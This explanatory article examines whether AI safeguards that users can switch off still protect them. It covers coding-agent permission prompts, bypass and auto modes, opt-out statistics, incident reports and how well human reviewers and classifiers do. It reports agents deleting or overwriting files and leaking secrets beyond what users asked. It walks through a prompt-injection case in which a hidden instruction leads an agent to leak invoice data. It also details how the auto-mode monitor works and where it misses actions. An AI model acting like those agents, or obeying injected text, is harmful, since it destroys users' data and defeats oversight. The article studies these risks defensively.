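# Do AI safeguards still work when users are allowed to switch them off?

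## What it means to make a safeguard optional

Many AI products ship with protections that someone other than the maker can loosen or turn off. A well-known example is Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software on a user's computer) from the AI company Anthropic. According to *Permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, the agent in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action. The user can instead choose a bypass mode, in which the agent goes ahead without asking. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host computer.

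Auto mode lies between the two. A second AI model reviews the agent's actions for the user and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. In recent versions, interactive sessions begin in auto mode, so a user who changes nothing now sees few prompts. Two users of the same product can therefore have very different protection, and we can't tell how much they have from a description of the product alone. We also need to know which setting people start with, how many switch away from it, and how well the safeguard works for those who keep it.

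### Who holds the switch

A switchable safeguard is a protection that someone other than its maker can loosen or turn off. A fixed safeguard is one that no setting available to the user can turn off. The same protection can be switchable for one person and fixed for another. Vodafone, for example, filters adult content on its British mobile network. Its head of government affairs, Paul Morris, told the House of Lords Communications Committee that only customers aged 18 or over can remove the filter (*Children and the internet*, transcript of evidence, 2016). The filter is therefore switchable for a parent but fixed for a child of fifteen.

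A software update can also make a fixed safeguard optional. Anthropic lists a few actions that no mode of Claude Code approves automatically, including commands that the software recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the root of the file system. Even bypass mode therefore prompted the user before these deletions, but from version 2.1.311 users can turn that prompt off.

Four kinds of people commonly control whether a safeguard is on. One is the user, as with the permission prompt. A parent may control it for a child. The British provider Sky, for example, requires the account holder's password to change its home-broadband filter, and emails the account holder if the settings change. A developer who builds an app on another company's AI model may be able to loosen the model's content filters for everyone who uses the app, including people who never learn that a filter existed.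 An administrator can tighten or loosen safeguards for a whole organisation. In Claude Code, an administrator can block bypass mode for all staff or choose the mode in which everyone's sessions start.

Who can turn off a safeguard matters because the person who gains from turning it off is often not the person it protects. A programmer who bypasses prompts on a private machine mostly risks their own files, but doing so on a company's live systems exposes customers to third-party harm, meaning harm to people who did not choose the setting.

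### How protection goes

The most visible way to lose a protection is through a permanent setting. A Claude Code user can save a starting mode that applies to every later session on the machine, so someone who loosened the agent's restrictions for one tedious job in March may still be working without permission prompts in June. The first time a user starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Anthropic shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Once they accept, later sessions normally skip the dialog.

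A setting that applies to only one session does less lasting damage, because the next session returns to the default. Users can change Claude Code's mode mid-session, and some permission prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so a user annoyed by the interruption can use the same prompt to stop further ones.

Stored approvals are a less visible way to turn off permission prompts. Many prompts offer a choice along the lines of "yes, and don't ask again", which creates an allow rule, a stored instruction that lets the agent run a type of command without asking. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation, an approval for a shell command can carry over to all future sessions in the same code repository, while an approval for file edits lapses when the session ends. A user with dozens of these rules is still nominally in Manual mode. Anthropic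 evidently regards the broadest rules as a hazard, because entering auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, and leaving it restores them.

Finally, a user can approve requests without reading them. After dozens of harmless requests, the user presses the key out of habit. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. The prompt still appears every time and the settings don't change, so data on users' settings won't reveal it.

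### How much protection remains

A simple product puts these losses on one scale. Coverage is the share of dangerous events that occur while the safeguard is on. The catch rate is the share of dangerous events that the safeguard stops while it is on. Multiplying them gives residual effectiveness, the share of all dangerous events still stopped once switching-off is counted:

residual effectiveness = coverage × catch rate

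A hypothetical filter is on for 70% of dangerous events and stops 80% of those. Out of 100 dangerous events, it is on for 70 and stops 56, so its residual effectiveness is 56%. Of the 44 events that get through, the filter missed 14 and was off for 30. An engineer who looked only at the misses would see less than a third of those 44.

Coverage also limits how many events a safeguard can stop. At 70% coverage, even a perfect version of this filter would stop only 70 events in 100. Because the share of events stopped is coverage multiplied by the catch rate, adding a percentage point to the smaller number raises that share more. Lifting coverage from 70% to 80% raises the total from 56 to 64, while lifting the catch rate from 80% to 90% raises it to 63. The difference is small here, but it becomes large for a very accurate safeguard that hardly anybody keeps on.

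Coverage counts events, and companies mostly count users. The opt-out rate is the share of users, sessions or devices for which a safeguard that started on has been turned off. Suppose that 10% of users switch the filter off. If they face the same dangers as everyone else, coverage is 90%, and the filter stops 72 events in 100. But people who turn off a safeguard may well be those who do the riskiest things with the product. If that 10% account for 40% of the dangerous events, coverage is 60% and the filter stops 48. The opt-out rate is the same in both cases. (How to estimate coverage in practice is a matter for the later section on measurement.)

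Saved settings, one-session settings and allow rules all lower coverage. Approval fatigue lowers the catch rate without changing coverage. For example, a user might spot 80% of dangerous commands when reading the prompts, but read only half of them. That user stops 40% of the dangerous commands, even though the prompts are on for every event and the opt-out rate is zero.

### Why people keep the setting they start with

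An optional safeguard can be opt-in, meaning it is off until someone turns it on, or opt-out, meaning it is on until someone turns it off. Many people keep the default setting, even though both designs let them choose either one. Psychologists usually offer three explanations for this.

One reason people keep a default setting is effort, since changing it means knowing that it exists, finding it and deciding what to do about it. Another is implied endorsement, meaning that people read the default as the maker's advice and assume that someone better informed chose it for a reason. The last is that people treat the current setting as the reference point and judge any change as a gain or a loss, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size. A parent who already has a filter may feel that removing it gives up some of a child's safety, while a parent without one sees adding it only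 as a possible extra.

Keeping the default sometimes takes more effort than changing it, though. Users can ignore a web filter until it blocks a page they want, but they have to respond to a permission prompt every time it appears. Turning the prompts off takes effort only once, so over a week or so it is less work than leaving them on. Evidence about defaults that people rarely notice may therefore be of little use in predicting whether they will keep safeguards that repeatedly interrupt them.

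*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is the most cited measurement of the general effect of defaults. It pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which behavioural researchers would call a fairly large effect. A plain-language account from Columbia Business School, where three of the four authors worked, says that when there are two options, people pick the preselected one 27 percent more often. That figure makes most sense as percentage points, because if people's leanings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.68 standard deviations can raise an option's share of choices from about 37% to about 63%.

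In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) points out that the individual results behind that average ranged from −0.5, where the default made people less likely to choose the option, to 2, and that more than 90% of the variation between studies remained unexplained after the analysts accounted for every study feature they tested. White also cites newer policy research in which default effects were smaller and less consistent. In one case, making organ donation the default did not increase donation.

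In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues raised a broader challenge when they reanalysed a large collection of research on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Defaults, reminders and reworded labels are all nudges. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so the average effect across published studies is too high. After a statistical correction for this publication bias, Maier's team found no remaining evidence that nudges work on average. They allowed that particular nudges might work, because results varied so much between them.

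The dispute casts less doubt on defaults than on nudges in general, because an average across reminders, labels and defaults cannot establish the effect of defaults alone. But it is a good reason not to assume that the 0.68 figure applies to a new safety setting. Counts of what people did with a real safeguard are better evidence, and one of the fuller records covers web filters in British homes.

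### British broadband filters

In July 2013 the British government announced an agreement with BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, the country's four largest fixed-line internet providers. SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014) records that each provider promised to offer new customers a family-friendly filter by the end of 2013. The filter runs on the provider's network, so it covers every device on the home connection. No law required the companies to offer it. The four companies held about 90% of the market, according to the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Growing Up with the Internet*, and the agreement committed them to give customers an "unavoidable choice", in which they had to say whether they wanted filtering.

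Ofcom, the communications regulator, then gathered take-up figures from the companies. Open Rights Group, a campaign group that opposes default filtering, gives the 2014 figures in its commentary *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*. The trade news site ISPreview gives the 2015 figures in *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015).

| Provider | Take-up among new customers, 2014 report | Take-up among new and existing customers, to June 2015 |
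|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |

The table shows that few people took a filter when a company asked them to choose. Outside TalkTalk, no more than one new customer in twelve did. The columns count different people, so they do not show a trend. TalkTalk's figure fell by more than half in a year because the later count added many existing customers to the new ones.

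The companies also nudged customers toward turning the filters on. ISPreview describes a sign-up screen with the "Yes" box already ticked, and Sky highlighted its "yes" button. Open Rights Group reported that 20% of TalkTalk customers turned the filter on when the service was new, and that take-up was 36% after the company began ticking the box in advance. The group doubted the 36% figure because some of those customers might have been using only the virus protection.

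Sky then tried a stronger approach. In 2015, it emailed customers who had joined before the filter's launch in November 2013 and had never said whether they wanted it. If a customer did not reply, Sky turned the filter on, and the customer could turn it off again. Of these customers, 62% kept some form of parental control (Sky, 2015). Adam Kinsley, Sky's director of policy, told the House of Lords Communications Committee the following year that 70% of these customers had kept some kind of control, including the 62% with parental controls. He also said that about 8% to 10% of new customers had taken the filter when Sky asked them to choose. After the email exercise, Sky changed its sign-up so that the filter was already on when a new customer first went online, and take-up among new customers rose to over 60%.

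The two figures for Sky's new customers make the best comparison. The 62% figure covers people who had ignored earlier offers and then an email, so it leaves out many of the customers who felt strongly enough to refuse. New customers are a more typical group, and their take-up rose at least sixfold when the filter was on by default. Tony Close, who led Ofcom's reports on the filters, warned the House of Lords Communications Committee that the data set was small and that customer bases differ, Sky's being "very family-focused". That is a fair objection to comparing Sky with BT, but it matters much less when comparing Sky with itself, and Close too concluded that having filters on by default drives take-up. The comparison is still between customers from different years, not groups in an experiment, and both figures come from Sky, which was pleased with its policy.

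The size of the jump fits the explanations above and hints that effort and the reference point matter more than endorsement. A pre-ticked box already carries the provider's endorsement, but the customer has to deal with the screen anyway, and unticking the box takes a second. Once the filter is running, a customer who does not want it must log in to an account with a password and change the setting. The jump came when Sky's second design added this effort and a new reference point to an endorsement that was mostly there already.

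People drew opposite lessons from the same record. Open Rights Group took the low figures of 2014 as the public's real opinion, and argued that pre-ticked boxes work against genuine choice. Kinsley thought customers "quite liked it" once they had it. Virgin Media opposed turning filters on by default, arguing that people are better served when they take an active part in choosing the settings. Ofcom's Lindsey Fussell similarly said that filters have several levels, and that a parent who never looks at them may end up blocking the wrong things. The same company got both 8% and 60% by changing the default, so neither figure can reliably measure what customers want. If the two groups of new customers were alike, roughly half of them would have kept whichever setting they were given. The House of Lords Communications Committee sided with Sky, and recommended that all internet providers and mobile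 operators be required to turn filters on by default and let adults switch them off.

Take-up also does not show how many children are covered, because it includes homes without children. Open Rights Group complained that Ofcom had not asked the companies which of the filtered homes had children. Home filters also do not cover children when they go online through mobile networks, at school or at friends' houses, and some children can get round them at home. In the surveys that ISPreview summarises, a quarter of parents thought their child could get past the home network filter. One child in ten claimed to know how to disable a filter or control, and 6% said they knew how to use a proxy site or a private network connection, but only 1% said they had done it.

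## Coding agents: how many users turn off permission prompts

Unlike a web filter, a coding agent's permission prompts interrupt the user all day, so they are a good test of whether users keep a default safeguard on when doing so takes constant effort.

### What a permission prompt protects

A coding agent consists mainly of a language model and a program around it called the harness. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out on the user's computer, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that one session can involve hundreds of file operations and commands, all with the user's privileges. An agent fixing a bug in one project can therefore usually read the user's login keys, edit other programs' settings or delete personal documents, unless something stops it.

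A permission prompt pauses this loop. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command. The user can approve the command once, approve it and similar commands in future, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse it. Commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, normally run without a prompt.

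A permission prompt shows the command, but users can't always tell from it what the command will do. For example, a familiar build command may run a script from a package that a stranger wrote, and the prompt shows only the build command.

Besides choosing bypass mode, users can stop the prompts with allow rules, which they write themselves or save by answering "don't ask again". A small change in wording can greatly change what a rule covers. A rule for the command that displays a project's history permits very little, while a rule for every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can.

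Anthropic restricts bypass mode in some ways. Users can't switch to it during a session unless they enabled it at the start. On Mac and Linux computers, the software won't run in this mode with full administrator privileges unless it detects a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. Deny rules, which forbid particular commands, still apply.

The main competing tools all offer an equivalent. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and so has an interest in the subject, lists one each for OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor in *YOLO Mode* (2026). Cursor's *Run modes* calls its version "Run Everything" and recommends it to people who accept the risk and want no prompts. Codex has separate settings for prompts and the sandbox, which other tools tend to combine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a user can turn off the prompts and keep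 the sandbox, which by default confines the agent's edits to the current project and blocks network access. The user can also turn off both, which OpenAI marks as not recommended. Two people who have turned off prompts may therefore have very different levels of protection.

The starting settings also differ. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Codex and Cursor let the agent change files inside the project without asking, while Claude Code in Manual mode, Gemini CLI and Copilot ask first. Codex users therefore have fewer prompts to get tired of. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. The opt-out rate for Claude Code, the source of nearly all the published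 figures, may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for Codex.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provided the first large set of figures. It analysed how people used Claude Code when manual approval of each action was the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

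Those 750-session users were unusually heavy users. The analysis covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have auto-approved everything from their first week. The rise from 20% to 40% therefore probably reflects both individuals changing their habits and lighter users dropping out of the comparison as the session count goes up. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to users steadily gaining trust, and adds that some may have been setting up the product to suit themselves.

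The researchers also counted interruptions, when a user stops the agent while it is working. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

These numbers could mean that users become less vigilant. They may turn off the prompts because nothing bad has happened for a few weeks, and they still let about 91% of turns run without stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press account of the study, leans toward this reading, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

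Anthropic prefers to interpret this as a change in how people supervise agents. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches its work and stops it when it goes wrong. On this view, a person can oversee an agent well without approving each action, if they can step in when it matters. Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

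The rise in interruptions suggests more than plain neglect, since people who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more often. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. But stopping a dangerous command does not appear among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that.

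So these users seem to be checking whether the work is going well rather than watching for damage. An interruption also comes after an action has begun, and a computer can delete a folder before anyone can stop it. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may interrupt more simply because they give the agent harder tasks. The interruption rate also covers all sessions together, so we can't tell whether the people who interrupt are the ones who auto-approve.

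Both readings can be right about the same user, who may pay more attention to the project and less to each command. The loss of attention to commands is the more worrying change for residual effectiveness, and it may be greatest on the most complex tasks. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

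### The figures from mid-2026

Four months later Anthropic had more direct counts. They appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes the position in June:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

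These numbers are high for a protection that was on by default. More than 60% of Sky's new customers kept a web filter that was already running, whereas 62% of users here had loosened the safeguard at least once. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the first counts people who kept a setting and the second counts people who changed one at least once. Still, they fit the idea that people are much less likely to keep a default that repeatedly interrupts them.

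The three percentages have different denominators, and some are unclear. Anthropic does not define an "active" user, who might be someone who opened the program that day or that month. It also does not say whether the "users" in the 62% figure are the same active command-line users or everyone with an account.

The 62% figure also includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command and people who have worked in bypass mode every day since spring. It would be wrong to add this figure to the 49.5%, because many people must be in both groups. Clicking "don't ask again" saves an allow rule, but it is unclear whether Anthropic counted those rules as "manually created."

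Anthropic reports that 5% have allow rules that permit any shell command, and "another 43%" have rules for programs such as Python or Node, which it regards as nearly equivalent. If both are percentages of all active users, they add up to 48%, so almost everyone who had written a rule had written one broad enough to make most prompts pointless. If they are percentages of the people who had written rules, only about 24% of active users had such a rule. The first reading seems likelier, because 48% is so close to the 49.5% of active users who had written any allow rule. The share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

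The 25% figure counts sessions, so it cannot tell us how many people use bypass mode. Imagine ten users, nine of whom run 10 sessions a week in Manual mode while the tenth runs 30 in bypass mode. A quarter of the 120 sessions are in bypass mode, but only one user in ten ever turned it on. The figure leaves out anyone who began with prompts and switched later. It also does not separate sessions in isolated environments, where Anthropic advises using this mode, from sessions on somebody's main computer. (A later section uses the 25% to estimate how much protection remains.)

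June's 25% isn't comparable with February's 20% and 40%, so the figures don't show a trend. The February study counted sessions with full auto-approval and grouped them by the user's experience. The June figure counts sessions that began in one specific mode, and by then some users had moved to auto mode instead.

Anthropic published the June figures to explain why it was replacing manual prompts as the default, and it chose numbers that supported the change. The figures still deserve attention because they reflect badly on a safeguard the company had relied on. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode, and the other plans followed. Users who had already saved a different starting mode kept it, although the software might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Someone who had made bypass mode their personal default in May could therefore decline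 the switch and keep using bypass mode.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also report, without giving percentages, that frustrated users switch to Codex's Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and its rules. Among OpenAI's own staff, they found a "sizable minority" who had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had given standing approval to a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off. Since these people work at an AI company, inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

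### What the public settings files contain

The best evidence from outside the companies comes from files that users published, mostly incidentally. Claude Code stores a project's saved permissions in a settings file. UpGuard (2026), a company that sells security products, collected 18,470 of these files from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and counted the permissions they granted.

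| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download from or send data to any web address | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to an online repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program through Node | 14.4% |
| Open a shell and run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. People used the settings almost entirely to give permission, perhaps because the prompt lets them save an approval but not a permanent refusal. The 1.1% excludes deny rules that users or their employers keep in other settings files.

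Letting an agent delete files mainly puts the user at risk, but letting it push code changes also puts other people at risk. UpGuard points out that a permission rule saved for a hobby project can let the agent push changes to any repository the user has access to, including an employer's. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in a web page or document that makes the agent push harmful code to everyone who uses the software.

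The sample is far from random. Developers normally keep these files out of shared code, so those who published them may be less careful or less experienced than most, or may have seen no harm in publishing them. People who never saved a permission are probably missing. UpGuard also counts each file as a user, although one person can have a file for every project, which could make its figures too high or too low. For example, someone with a broad rule in only one of ten projects has loosened the safeguard, but nine of their ten files would look strict.

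Some rules also permit less than they appear to. UpGuard found that 29% of files allowed a file-searching command that can also delete files or run other programs, and it counted this as a serious risk. But in Manual mode, current versions of Claude Code still ask before using the command to do either, even when the user has a general rule allowing it.

Allowing for all this, the files are roughly consistent with Anthropic's count. At most 31.5% of them could have had a rule for Python, Node or a shell, while Anthropic seems to report that 48% of active users had broad rules in June. We would expect some difference because one figure counts files and the other counts people. UpGuard published its analysis in January, and if allow rules were already spreading by a percentage point a week, their growth between then and June could explain the rest. UpGuard has an interest in alarming customers,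 but that is less of a worry for simple counts like these than for its description of what attackers might do.

### What switching off has cost

It's much harder to measure the damage that follows when people turn prompts off. Zhong and colleagues made the most systematic attempt, gathering 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, across 13 agent frameworks. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report bugs, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and checked its work.

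Auto-approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files. The protection was still off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Prompts might not have prevented all 80. In 31 reports, a few of which are also among the 80, a prompt did appear but didn't tell the user enough to judge the command. The next section covers how well people review the prompts they still see. Auto-approval is also rarely the only cause. The researchers traced 168 reports partly to mistakes by the model and 218 partly to weak protections in the harness, so in many cases a prompt was one of several things that might have stopped the damage.

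Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 show that an attack would work, and 83 describe a weakness without any demonstrated damage. The published total of 80 reports for auto-approval does not separate these groups, so it is not a count of accidents.

Public reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because they don't show how many sessions ran with prompts on or off, or how many in each group ended in damage. Auto-approval appears in 28% of the reports, and bypass mode accounted for 25% of Claude Code sessions in June 2026, but the similar percentages don't show that turning off the prompts makes little difference. The reports come from many products and end three months before the June count. A report that doesn't mention the user's settings is unlikely to count as auto-approved, even if the prompts were off. People also tend to post about a wiped drive more than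 about a lost afternoon's work.

The same gap rules out comparisons between products. Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports and Copilot in 28, but the difference may be due to how many people use each tool and where they complain about it.

The reports are better evidence about the kinds of harm that occur. Among the 207 that described an incident or a working attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42% the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss, and only 31% were easy to repair.

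Anthropic argues that experienced users can safely watch outcomes. This works well for a bad edit that the user can reverse in a few seconds, but not for permanent losses, such as a lost file with no backup or a leaked password. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, but noticing does not undo a permanent loss, so something has to stop the action before it happens.

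In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Most of those were presumably intended, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly every prompt that users skip would have been about something harmless, which helps explain why they feel safe skipping them.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and wider catalogue, with 199 verified incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 involving agents of every kind. Coding agents formed the largest group, with 67. Most of the 199 were demonstrations by researchers or problems that companies found in their own tests, but 72 caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data, with 32 cases. The total number of incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136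 in the first ten months of 2026. This may not mean a higher risk per session, because the use of agents also grew quickly. Anthropic estimates that the proportion of GitHub projects showing signs of a coding agent at work has more than doubled since late 2025. Wang and colleagues labelled each incident by cause, setting and harm, but not by whether the user had turned off the prompts, so their catalogue can't show how many of the 72 a prompt might have stopped.

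## Permission prompts compared with automatic checks

Users who keep permission prompts enabled approve nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate in Claude Code. In August, Anthropic reported 97%.

Careful users could also have an approval rate that high. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes will approve 98% of them, which is hard to distinguish from the 100% approved by a user who never looks. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, which is better evidence that they are willing to refuse some requests. But a user may reject a plan because it leaves out a feature or takes the wrong approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many people would notice a danger.

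### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic measured more directly how often people stop a dangerous command by showing one to 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage.

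The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone, so people like these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check.

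The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could be because the testers who answered that many prompts were faster clickers from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why the rate was so low to begin with, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

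The artificial set-up may explain part of that. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and people paid to work through a test project have a reason to keep it moving. A programmer working on an employer's live database would presumably read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

The experiment also tested only commands that were recognisably dangerous from their text, which suits a classifier that judges text. It didn't measure how often either side refused harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Finally, Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

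These objections make the exact figure of 13.6% more doubtful than the finding about which check did better. If real users refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still stop only 54% of them.

### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user can approve a dangerous action, because prompts don't always show what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a build command that deletes only temporary files in one project but also deletes the source code in another. The user sees the same prompt in both projects.

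Sometimes the missing information is in the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine.

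Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
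| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last version added no facts but stated their combined effect in one place: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, so sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The rate of unsafe approvals was about 8 percentage points lower than with the log. After statistical adjustment, the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4, so this version may not have helped.

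With the ordinary prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for the paid testers. The two groups had different tasks, but the volunteers also had several advantages. They knew their job was to judge requests, and they judged only a dozen, half of which were unsafe. They still approved more than half of the unsafe requests, which the missing information can explain but fatigue hardly can.

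But better prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 ordinary prompts would take about 27 minutes and 100 consequence summaries about 55. Showing every user a consequence summary for every command may therefore tire them sooner.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, most of these decisions go to the reviewing AI model, or classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code takes an action through the following steps, with some exceptions, and stops at the first one that applies:

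1. Stored rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, which would let many of the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project normally need no review. Users can inspect and reverse such edits if they keep earlier versions of the project.
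3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.

The version that Anthropic described in March worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, this filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. A slower second stage, in which the model reasoned before answering, re-examined the flagged actions and cut wrong blocks to 0.4%.

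The second stage also made the classifier miss more dangerous actions. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so careful people can catch dangers of this kind. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

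In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. To lift a block under the current rules, a user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval normally covers only one action.

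Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to send code to an online repository. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when the software condenses a long session. A deny rule remains in force, so it is safer for important restrictions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate scanner checks incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious content. The disadvantage of withholding file contents is that the classifier may have no information about what a program already in the project contains.

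Some actions remain blocked in auto mode whatever the user says in the conversation. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must run the command personally or leave auto mode. The block isn't a fixed safeguard, because the user can switch modes.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and permission prompts return. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the agent is running unattended, the action stays blocked and the agent continues without it.

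At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode by default, about 10% of sessions between mid-May and August included at least one block.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as an opt-in safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 launch announcement, offered it to Team customers as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. The company presented it mainly as a safer alternative to bypass mode. By August, it was arguing that auto mode was also safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts. That month, auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans, so users on those plans had to opt out if they didn't want it.

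Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider at first kept Manual mode as their default so that administrators had time to review the change. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code then made auto mode the default on every plan and provider. It came out between 18 September, the date Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* gives for the earlier version 2.1.277, and 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default.

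On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations.

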